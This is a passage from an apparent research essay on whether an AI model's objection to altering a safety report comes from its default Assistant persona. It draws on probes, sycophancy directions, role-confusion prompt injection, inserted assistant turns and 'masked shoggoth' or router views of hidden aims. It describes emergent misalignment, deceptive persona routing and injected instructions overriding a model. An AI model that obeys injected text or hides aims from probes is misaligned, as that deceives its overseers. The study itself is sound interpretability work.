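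In three of its emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals even though some of its activations resembled role-play. Danilov and colleagues suggest that refusal may override or mask the immersive mode. These cases are limited but direct evidence that a model can produce a standard refusal while in such a state.

A model can therefore speak in a role and as the Assistant at the same time. It makes more sense to ask which parts of Marta's refusal would disappear without the role.

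### Testing whether a role changes what a model treats as true

One way to test whether a model believes what it says in a role is to give it a character who disagrees with it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) did this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with a smaller Qwen model as a check.

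For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed. For Darwin, one was that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The model also wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have rejected, on matching topics. Because both sets are false, a difference between them should come from the persona.

The researchers measured the model's internal response with a *truth probe*, a classifier trained on activations to separate true statements from false ones. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the personas. The probe computes a score from the activation h at a statement's last token:

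s = w · h + b

Here w is the direction that best separates true from false, and b is a constant. To compare models, they rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

c = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a statement that scores −1 gets c = (−1 + 2) / 5 = 0.2. A rise in c after the model takes on a persona would suggest that the model now treats the statement as closer to true.

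They also tested behaviour. In the *challenge test*, they put one of the false claims into the model's own turn and then told the model that many experts disagreed. A judge model recorded whether the tested model defended the claim, withdrew it or hedged. In the *generalization test*, they asked the model a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

Sturgeon and colleagues created the historical personas in four ways:

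- A system prompt described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the context gave facts about the character's life without naming the character.
- *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in the character's voice.
- *Character training* started from a short written constitution for the character. The model learned to prefer answers that followed it over its own out-of-character answers, and then trained on descriptions of itself written as the character.

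Emergent misalignment was also studied for comparison. In the main Llama version, the model was trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, which gave bad medical advice. Afterward, 6% of its answers to unrelated open questions were misaligned, up from 0%.

### How firmly the characters hold their beliefs

The prompted and fine-tuned models played their parts well. With a system prompt, Llama gave the character's identity in every answer to questions such as its name and birthplace. After persona fine-tuning, it did so 98.4% of the time. But the fine-tuned model rarely defended the character's false beliefs:

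| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim | Rise on the truth scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 or +0.20 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

Models given a persona through prompts defended their claims even less than models fine-tuned on one. The fine-tuned models also often withdrew a claim without leaving the role. A model could withdraw its claim that the aether exists and still speak as Darwin. The same could happen with an objection, so if Marta backs down when the employee pushes, that doesn't mean the model has stopped playing Marta.

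Character training had a much larger effect. The trained model defended the character's beliefs 62.3% of the time, but defended matching falsehoods that the character would reject only 13.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply defending every claim. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The misaligned model didn't play historical figures, so its behavioural results come from 390 other false statements, ranging from Holocaust denial to simple geography errors. Its increase on the truth scale covers only statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. The figures for character training are increases relative to the matching falsehoods, while the other two are raw increases.

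The lower figure for character training comes from layer 30 and the higher one from layer 56. The higher figure is probably more reliable, because when Sturgeon and colleagues applied the original truth probe to statements in chat format, it did no better than chance around layer 30 but had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56. An AUC of 0.92 means the probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time.

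Emergent misalignment affected the model more deeply than persona fine-tuning did, and the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Llama trained on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the medical dataset, defended her false beliefs only 3.3% of the time. In the same comparison, the misaligned model defended its own false claims 45.8% of the time.

But a firm defence doesn't necessarily show conviction about the subject, since the misaligned models also defended plain factual errors at high rates. If Marta refuses to give way, one should check whether she is just as firm about something trivial, such as the date on the report.

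The results of the probe and the challenge test were only partly related. Among the fine-tuned models, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it, but the average correlation within a persona was only 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to whether the model treats it as true.

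A separate probe distinguished beliefs a persona would accept from those it would reject with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003), so the model apparently represents what Darwin would say separately from what is true. It might also represent what Marta would object to separately from what the model itself treats as wrong, but nobody seems to have tested this.

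### When training turns the direction

Training can also change the directions. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new truth probes on the altered models and compared them with the original probe. After persona fine-tuning, the cosine similarity was about 0.97 at layer 30 and 0.82 at layer 56. At layer 56, it was 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training.

A researcher who keeps using the old probe may get a misleading answer. At layer 56, the original probe and scale showed a rise of only 0.04 after character training, compared with 0.20 for the new probe. Keeping the old direction but recalculating the 0 and 1 points on the trained model gave a rise of 0.39, so the outdated scale seems to have distorted the result more than the outdated direction did. The old probe and scale can also overstate a rise. For statements denying atrocities, they showed a rise of 0.48 after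 emergent misalignment, compared with 0.29 for the new ones.

These results are about the truth direction, but the Assistant Axis may have the same weakness. If the manufacturer trained its model to play Marta instead of describing her in a prompt, it should at least repeat the matched controls on the trained model, and preferably rebuild the axis too.

On a rebuilt axis, the default is whatever the trained model does without a role. If training had turned that default into Marta, her objection would look normal on the new axis, so the original model is still needed as a reference. Running the same objections through both models would show whether Marta is close to the new default and whether the new default has moved away from the old one. The second comparison would need care, because the two models' activations may no longer be on the same scale.

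### From historical beliefs to objections

The assistant objects that altering the safety report would make readers think the product is safer than the tests showed. That is a factual claim, but the objection also depends on a moral claim the assistant leaves unstated, that misleading readers would be wrong.

Sturgeon and colleagues' method applies fairly directly to the factual part of the objection. Their results suggest that telling a model to be Marta would change what it says much more than what it treats as true, whereas training her character into the model might change both. They also suggest that questioning an objection can provide evidence that its original wording can't. For example, the employee could reply that the legal department has approved the change, and a researcher could compare how often Marta and the default Assistant then drop the objection.

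The moral part of an objection is harder to assess because moral statements appeared only in the tests of emergent misalignment. The instructions for writing the personas' false beliefs excluded religious claims, aesthetic opinions and anything still debatable. In the misalignment tests with Llama, statements denying atrocities rose by 0.29 on the truth scale, but those endorsing crime rose by only 0.07 and those endorsing violence by 0.03. The model still defended false claims at high rates in every category.

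A truth probe is trained on factual statements, and a sentence such as "you should break promises to friends when it is inconvenient" isn't false in the same way as an error about a capital city. The probe may therefore miss a change in values that is obvious in behaviour. If Marta's objection hardly changes the probe's output, that is weak evidence about how the model weighs the harm to readers.

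Prompts may also affect evaluations more than factual beliefs. As the first section described, an evil persona prompt was enough to make Gilg and colleagues' internal measure of preference favour harmful tasks. That experiment used a different model and a different kind of measurement, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model prompted to play Marta holds her values as superficially as a model prompted to play Darwin holds his beliefs about physics.

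*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* gives another reason to treat the factual and moral parts of the objection separately. Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals shared a dominant direction, but each also had its own components. What researchers learned from safety refusals transferred better to knowledge-based refusals than the reverse. Neither kind of refusal is quite the same as the assistant's objection, but results about factual objections might likewise apply only partly to moral ones.

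Questionnaires can measure a character's stated values. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives models a persona and asks them to rate items from a standard survey about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One could compare Marta's ratings with the default Assistant's. If they matched, her objection would be unsurprising from either one. But the model also gives these ratings in character, so they can't show whether anything beneath the role has changed.

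The largest difference between Marta and the historical figures is that Marta agrees with the Assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues could distinguish Darwin's view from the model's usual view because the two differ on the aether. When a fine-tuned model's character made a claim that is still true today, the model defended it 64.9% of the time, more than four times as often as it defended the character's false beliefs. The model would probably also defend Marta's objection to altering the report because the Assistant shares it, even if the role contributed nothing.

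To measure what the role contributes, the manufacturer could give Marta a scruple that the default Assistant doesn't have, such as refusing to let anyone round a test result, even in a summary for the public. The employee could then challenge both objections in the same way. If Marta soon drops the objection to rounding but keeps the one about missing results, the second probably has support from outside the role. It might also last longer because the arguments for it are better. Putting the same two requests and challenges to the default Assistant would help check for this.

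## Objections that a prompt called for

A prompt can lead a model to object without giving it a character like Marta. The system prompt might ask the assistant to raise ethical concerns, the employee might press it until it agrees that altering the report is wrong, or someone might type an objection into the transcript as if the assistant had written it.

The Assistant Axis may not detect any of the three cases. The default Assistant ordinarily follows instructions and agrees with users, so it could do either without shifting to another persona.

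The trait vectors might help, but nobody seems to have taken such readings. These are predictions:

| Origin of the objection | Assistant Axis | Trait vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt asks for concerns | Close to the default | Sycophancy ordinary, conscientiousness perhaps higher |
| The employee presses for agreement | Close to the default if they discuss the report, lower if they discuss the model | Sycophancy higher |
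| Someone inserts the objection | Depends on the wording of the inserted text | Depends on the wording of the inserted text |

In the first case, the projection onto the sycophancy vector may stay at its usual level because the vector comes from replies that tell the user what they want to hear. The employee wants the results removed, so an objection that pleases the manufacturer but annoys the employee may not register as sycophantic.

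### Trait readings under a system prompt

If a system prompt calls for a trait, the model's activations should shift along that trait's vector. Karny and colleagues tested this by measuring the activations at the last token of the system prompt, before the model had written anything.

A Claude model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. The R² of a straight line relating the level to the reading is the share of the variation in the readings that the level accounts for.

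R² is easier to interpret as an error in levels. Five equally common levels from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2. If the reading rises by k per level and scatters around the line with standard deviation σ, then R² = 2k² / (2k² + σ²), which gives

σ / k = √( 2(1 − R²) / R² )

| Trait | R² | Scatter, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 | 0.5–0.9 |
| Sycophancy, encouraging | 0.56–0.57 | 1.2–1.3 |
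| Hallucination | 0.34 | 2.0 |

A prompt for a moderately sycophantic assistant could easily get the same reading as a prompt for one level more or less sycophancy. The reading would usually separate the extremes, but it couldn't reliably detect a prompt that encourages sycophancy only slightly.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the highest average R² on the same prompts. The levels also describe what the Claude model was asked to write, not how the chatbot then behaved. Shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so any comparison prompt should be about as long as the manufacturer's.

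None of the traits was a tendency to raise concerns. Someone could extract a vector for that tendency, and a high reading at the end of the system prompt would suggest that the model had registered an instruction to raise concerns, but it wouldn't show that the later objection depended on that instruction.

A more direct test is to run the request many times with and without the instruction, which doesn't require reading activations. Suppose the assistant objects 90% of the time with the instruction and 80% without it. Assuming the instruction never prevents an objection, about 10 in every 90 objections depended on it. If the assistant objected only 9% of the time without the instruction, about 81 in every 90 would have depended on it.

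### What a sycophancy reading could add

Suppose the system prompt says nothing about concerns, but the employee has doubts about the task and keeps asking, "You do think this is wrong, don't you?" If the employee sticks to the safety report, the reading on the axis will probably stay near the default. It might fall if the employee attacks the assistant's caution instead. Lu and colleagues found a low reading after one message that said, "You're still hedging, still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine".

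An objection's score on the sycophancy vector could help where the axis can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that objections score 2 on average when users pressed for them and 0 when unprompted, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. By the likelihood formula from the calibration example, a score of 2 favours the user's influence by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1.

But the conversation might have been warm and flattering throughout. If objections the assistant would have made anyway have an average score of 1.5 in such conversations, the ratio falls to exp(0.125), or about 1.1 to 1. The high score would then reflect the assistant's tone rather than its reason for objecting. An assistant can praise the employee's integrity and still have its own reasons for leaving the results in.

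The vector may also fail to separate pleasing the user from agreeing with them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simple facts that the model had been shown to know. The paper uses *sycophantic agreement* for cases where a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats it, and *genuine agreement* for cases where the user says 6 and the model repeats that. It also studied praise, such as telling the user that they are brilliant.

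In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the mean-difference directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering along each direction mainly changed the behaviour it came from, so the model seems to represent the three behaviours separately, even though the two kinds of agreement can look the same in the text.

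Sincere agreement could therefore look like sycophancy in a reading from an early layer. The definitions raise a harder problem for objections, because the employee is pressing the assistant to say that hiding adverse results is wrong, which the default Assistant probably accepts already. Under these definitions, the agreement would look more like the genuine kind even if the assistant would never have mentioned it without the pressure. So a low reading on the sycophantic-agreement direction wouldn't rule out the employee's influence either.

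### Different kinds of pressure

How the employee applies pressure may matter too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry a user's opinion, using factual questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer.

Their main method was *patching*, which means replacing part of the model's activations in one run with the corresponding part from another run. If activations from the run without the opinion restore the correct answer, the replaced part helped cause the error. They measured the effect as

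(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the suggested one. A value of 0 means that patching did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last token of the prompt around layer 12, but the model didn't start retrieving its answer until layer 17. Much of the opinion's effect passed through a small set of *attention heads*, components that move information between tokens. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy on plain questions nearly unchanged.

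Eight of the 10 most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it, and also when the user suggested it in a later turn. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10. Some of the other heads seemed to suppress the original answer instead of promoting a particular new one.

If this carries over to objections, "I think this edit is wrong" and "Are you sure about this edit?" could lead to the same refusal through different internal processes, and a sycophancy vector extracted from one kind of conversation might fail to detect sycophancy in the other. The study covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions with known answers, so extending it to moral objections is speculative.

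To check whether pressure from the employee caused the objection, the researcher could replay the conversation with an employee who insists that the edit is fine, and again with one who offers no opinion. If the assistant still objects when the employee wants it to comply, a wish to please doesn't explain the objection. If it objects only to employees who already disapprove, their pressure is the most likely cause, regardless of the sycophancy score.

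### Inserted objections and role probes

In the third case, the model may not have produced the objection. Software that calls a model usually sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier replies. Someone with access to that software can add a reply in which the assistant objects, and the model will process it with the rest of the conversation.

An objection that a prompt called for could still produce a reading near the default on the axis. The activations come from the model processing the text, so text that sounds like an assistant will probably produce activations like an assistant's. Research on how models represent the source of a text supports this.

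Chat software marks each part of a conversation with a *role*, such as user, assistant or tool output. The role is a position in the conversation, not a character, so Marta and the default Assistant both speak in the assistant role.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers, or *role probes*, to estimate which role a model assigns to a piece of text. For each token, a probe gives a probability for each role. To train the probes, they took ordinary web text and put the same passages inside the markers for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output). Since the passages were identical, the probes could learn only how the markers changed the activations. Real conversations would have been poor training data because user messages have user markers and also sound like users.

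The probes responded to style even though style was not part of their training. In a conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. The reasoning still scored 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text. In a larger test on four models, text written by users scored 76% to 88% for the user role even inside tool-output markers.

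How high a text scores for the user role seems to affect the model's behaviour. In a prompt injection attack, text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model should ignore. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the injected instructions scored lowest for the user role and 70% of the time when they scored highest.

An objection that sounds like an assistant might therefore register as the assistant's even if it came from a document the employee uploaded. Role probes could test this, but they couldn't show whether the text sounds like Marta or the default Assistant. They are linear classifiers and have been tested on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

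### How models mark their own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, approached the question from the other side. They kept the text the same and changed only its role, placing each of 150 neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message. They then checked whether the model's activations set the assistant version apart. For each layer, they calculated

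R_A = D_US / [ (D_AU + D_AS) / 2 ]

where D_US is the distance between the activations for the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of those. If the user and system versions are 2 apart and the assistant version is 5 from both, R_A is 0.4. A low value means that the assistant version stands alone.

By this measure, 13 of the 25 open models tested marked their own messages in some of their later layers. Seven of those 13, and none of the other 12, could also recognise their own messages when asked who had written them. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in an assistant message and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere.

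To test whether recognition depends on the mark, Li and colleagues found eight directions per layer along which assistant and user versions differed most. They then edited each activation x as follows:

x ← x + (y − x)BBᵀ

Here y is the activation at the same point when the text has the other role, and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit replaces x's values along those directions with y's and leaves the rest of x unchanged. For example, if activations had only two numbers and B contained only the first axis, x = (5, 2) and y = (1, 3) would give (1, 2).

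*Removal* gives an assistant message the values of a user message, and *installation* does the reverse. The table shows how often some of the models answered "you" and how much of the gap between assistant and user messages each edit closed.

| Model | "You" for assistant message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
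| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal worked in every edited model, but installation was less consistent. The edited models still correctly answered at least 93% of unrelated questions about the text and arithmetic, so the edits didn't simply confuse them. Some also played differently in a number game where the right move depended on who had written an earlier message, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to a complete reversal.

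The mark depends on the role that the conversation assigns to a text, not on who wrote it. The models hadn't written any of the descriptions, but they treated the ones in assistant messages as their own. An objection inserted as an assistant message should therefore carry the same mark as one the model wrote, so the mark can't be used to detect the insertion. The mark might help explain why a model defends words it never wrote. Someone could test this by removing the mark from an inserted objection and checking whether the model abandons the objection more readily.

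These results are compatible with the role-probe results, in which style outweighed the markers. Li and colleagues' descriptions were neutral, so their style gave little clue to the author and the markers had more influence. In an inserted objection, the style and the markers would usually both suggest that the assistant wrote it.

The mark can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. With reasoning off, omitting that block lowered the probability of answering "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

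### Whether the model disowns the text

Some models notice text inserted into their replies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it in the next turn, the model called it an accident. When the researchers also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It evidently used those earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

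The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model flags inserted text as foreign, while a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affects whether it returns to its usual answer. The assistant might therefore not flag an inserted objection written in ordinary assistant language, but might still drop it and edit the report if it would normally have done so.

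If the assistant keeps the objection, it may just be staying consistent with the transcript, so this is weaker evidence that the assistant would have objected unaided. The manufacturer can check by deleting the inserted text and having the assistant answer the original request several times. If the inserted text is only the opening of a reply, a persona reading should leave out the opening and average over the tokens the model wrote, although the opening will still have influenced them.

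## What a reading near the default does and does not establish

Suppose the measurement goes as well as possible. The refusal to remove the adverse test results scores +0.3 on the calibrated scale, the matched controls behave as expected, and the sycophantic and dramatic vectors give ordinary readings. The manufacturer might draw any of five conclusions, some of which the reading supports much better than others.

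| Conclusion | What the default reading contributes | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| No other known persona is speaking | Good evidence against distinctive characters, little against a reviewer like Marta | The system prompt, and a direction for each close rival |
| The trained Assistant typically objects to this request | Very little | Many fresh runs of the request |
| The Assistant holds this stance stably | Very little | Runs with other wording, other listeners and some pressure |
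| Nothing else in the system has a contrary aim | Depends on an unsettled theory of what the model is | Evidence about how the model behaves outside the persona |
| The objection is correct | Nothing directly | The test results and the report |

The first four conclusions go progressively further beyond the measured reply. Correctness is separate, since an objection can be correct even if the other conclusions are all false.

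### From one refusal to a stable stance

The word "known" matters in the first conclusion. In the calibration example, a score of +0.3 favoured the default over a theatrical character by about 13.5 to 1. The evidence against a persona that nobody thought to test is weaker, because nobody knows where it would score. Suppose objections from such personas average −2 but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2. When two speakers A and B have averages a and b and different standard deviations s_A and s_B, the likelihood ratio for a score z is

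(s_B / s_A) × exp( (z − b)² / (2s_B²) − (z − a)² / (2s_A²) )

For the default (average 0, standard deviation 1) against an untested persona, this gives 2 × exp(0.661 − 0.045), or about 3.7 to 1.

As with objections to retraining, even identifying the speaker perfectly wouldn't show that the Assistant typically objects. Only fresh runs can show how often it refuses. If 20 fresh runs all ended in refusal, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is at least 86%, because a model with a lower rate would refuse 20 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

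Fresh runs can also show whether the Assistant's reason is stable. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with the game of 20 questions. A language model asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, but makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits. The Assistant's reason for a refusal could vary in the same way. If it cites misled readers in one run, legal liability in another and company policy in a third, its tendency to refuse may be stable, but the reason it gave in any one run is a poor guide to what it will refuse next.

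Shanahan and colleagues propose a similar test for false statements, which is to sample the model's answer repeatedly. The answers will vary widely if the model is making things up, but will be nearly the same each time if it is playing a sincere but mistaken character. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but it has to adapt to what each listener knows, so asking in different contexts can expose it. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

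The manufacturer could likewise have an employee, an auditor and a sales manager each ask the assistant whether the altered report would be acceptable. If the assistant warned the employee that the change would mislead readers but told the sales manager that it was harmless, the assistant wouldn't have a stable stance, even if every reply scored near the default.

A stable stance should also extend to related cases. Marks and colleagues reason that if the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful queries, we can predict that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. For the safety report, it would be more practical to check whether the assistant also objects to a misleading chart or a backdated inspection.

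### Whether the default is only a performance

One might object that this work identifies only the persona that training reinforced most. Developers trained the Assistant to turn down requests like this one, so a reading near the default would show only that the training worked.

Shanahan and colleagues provide a theory that fits this objection. They compare a chatbot to an improvising performer. Its characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the system that simulates them has none, so "it is role-play all the way down". On this account, users who coax a chatbot into threats or abuse have only called up another character, even if they think they have exposed its real nature. By the same reasoning, neither the default Assistant nor a drifted persona is the model's true voice when it objects.

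However, Shanahan and colleagues' paper is about base models. They say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects their metaphor, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. The default Assistant is largely a product of such training, so their argument applies less securely to it than to other characters.

The usual reply is that training can produce a real and stable disposition. An accountant's refusal to sign false accounts also comes from training, and investors can still rely on it. The philosopher David Chalmers describes the models we talk to as "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires" in a seminar abstract for his paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, on the Simons Foundation's website. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind*, a draft paper on role-play and deception, that a system has a quasi-belief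 if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. Roughly, this means that attributing the belief helps to explain and predict what the system does. The manufacturer can therefore say, without deciding whether its assistant has a mind, that the assistant quasi-believes the edit would mislead readers.

A reading near the default is probably enough for predicting refusals, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the objection comes from a being with interests of its own. A persona reading leaves out phenomenology, meaning what experience is like from the inside. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticizes Chalmers for the same omission, arguing that it largely sidesteps the interesting question.

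Chalmers also makes the stronger claim that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", as quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online post about a debate he had on Twitter. According to Berger and Dung, he connects the difference between role-playing and realizing with persistence. If a model always did what a character with certain beliefs and desires would do, calling its behaviour role-play would not help predict it, so the model would have that character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. How persistent a model must be is an open question. The drift experiments suggest that current models act as the Assistant more persistently when they edit documents than when they discuss their own nature. If so, it is more plausible that a model realizes the Assistant in the refusal over the safety report than in an objection to retraining.

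Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, replied with an example. If someone in a transcript asks John F. Kennedy when he was born, a model will write "I was born in 1917" as Kennedy's answer. It seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and if it produces the Assistant's lines in the same way, it isn't obvious why the Assistant should be different.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that the Assistant describes the system far better than Kennedy does. A model that acts as the Assistant finds the users, files and Python interpreter that the Assistant would expect. A model that acts as Kennedy can't walk anywhere or sign a cheque, and it knows programming languages that Kennedy couldn't have known. The post therefore predicts that it would be hard to train a model on many coding tasks and have it still regard itself as a 1960s president. The prediction is reasonable,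 but the post doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

The post also argues that current interpretability methods probably couldn't settle the dispute. A man who came to believe that he was Jesus would probably still represent most of the world with the same brain activity as before, so similar activations for the Assistant and for Kennedy wouldn't prove that the two have the same status. Similarly, Berger and Dung argue that an internal representation of a belief could be the model's own belief or a belief of the character it was playing, and it isn't obvious how to tell which. A persona reading has the same limitation, because it can show that the refusal came from the Assistant but not whether the model shares the Assistant's concern or only represents it.

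People who disagree about whether a model has its persona's mental states could still use a reading near the default to predict the model's next refusal. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions: that the model has those mental states (realism), that it simulates the persona (simulationism), and that it generates the persona as a fictional character (fictionalism). The paper defends fictionalism, partly because realism can't explain how training would give a model those mental states, but it also treats ordinary psychological language as an effective tool for predicting what models do.

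They might still disagree about how many speakers there are. Chalmers argues in his abstract that the quasi-agents are virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view, the manufacturer's 20 fresh runs sample 20 similar speakers, and "the Assistant objects to this" is a claim about a population, like "accountants refuse to sign false accounts".

### Whether anything lies behind the persona

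A stable Assistant could still be part of a system that has other aims. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model is like a *masked shoggoth*, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, perhaps inscrutable ones, and could override the Assistant in unusual circumstances. At the other extreme, the model is like an *operating system* that runs a simulation with the Assistant as a person inside it, and all the goals belong to the Assistant or other simulated characters.

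| View | Where goals can come from | What a default reading would show |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The model itself, as well as its personas | Which mask is on, but not the aims behind it |
| Unfaithful actor | Another persona that plays the Assistant and may distort the part | The part in the play, and perhaps some trace of the actor |
| Router | The personas, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | The chosen persona, but not why the mechanism chose it |
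| Operating system | The personas alone | Most of what there is to know about who is objecting |

The last column is inference, since Marks and colleagues don't discuss readings taken during objections. The actor is the most promising case for persona vectors, because it would be a human-like character whose traits researchers might measure.

The router is harder to detect. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads users even though neither character lies.

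A router could produce objections in the same way. A model might learn to use a scrupulous persona when a request mentions safety tests and a less careful one otherwise. If both personas were close to the default, each reading would look normal, and the reading on a dishonesty vector wouldn't rise either. The manufacturer could test for this by making the same unethical request without the usual cues, such as by asking the assistant to "tidy" a table in a way that drops the adverse results.

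A relaxed version of the operating system view allows post-training to add simple machinery, such as a content filter, that can produce a refusal with little contribution from the persona. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found a small share of features specific to post-trained models, under 1% in one study, and these often relate to behaviours such as refusal. A filter could therefore trigger a refusal that is still worded as the Assistant would word it and still gives a default reading. To test this, researchers could steer the model towards a careless persona. If the refusal stayed exactly the same, the persona would probably not be its main cause.

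Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly behave like base models and don't seem to have coherent goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, it continued the line as if it were part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem.

Other evidence counts against the purest form of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant the model would do a task it likes, such as a probability problem, and tails meant one it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't writing as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides, it systematically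 favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

The result may mean that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences, or that it has learned to predict that events turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues also suggest "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. A similar experiment could use the safety report, with heads for summarising the adverse results and tails for removing them. A strong bias towards heads would suggest that the preference isn't confined to the Assistant's replies, but it couldn't rule out a contrary aim that appears only in rarer situations.

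Asking the model about hidden aims isn't a reliable alternative. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued the thought by naming the goal as making paperclips. They think it is extremely unlikely that training gave the model this goal. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably chose it as a plausible secret for an AI character.

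A default reading can't establish that the whole system shares the Assistant's objection, because the persona may not explain all of the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why it might explain nearly all of it. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing the personas from pre-training is a simple way to produce the behaviour developers reward. But neural networks with no pre-training have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona, and more post-training might create aims outside it. When they published in February 2026, Marks and colleagues had not found that the persona account had become less predictive during 2025, although post-training had grown substantially. They remain unsure which view is right. *On the functional self of LLMs* also reports hints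 that models' beliefs and behaviour aren't simply those of the assistant persona.

### When a Claude model voices a concern

The same uncertainty applies to concerns that deployed models have voiced about themselves. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product, though in their experience it hasn't expressed resentment towards Anthropic. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as evidence that Claude models express distress when users keep making harmful requests. They present both as observations of behaviour and give no persona readings to show which persona was speaking.

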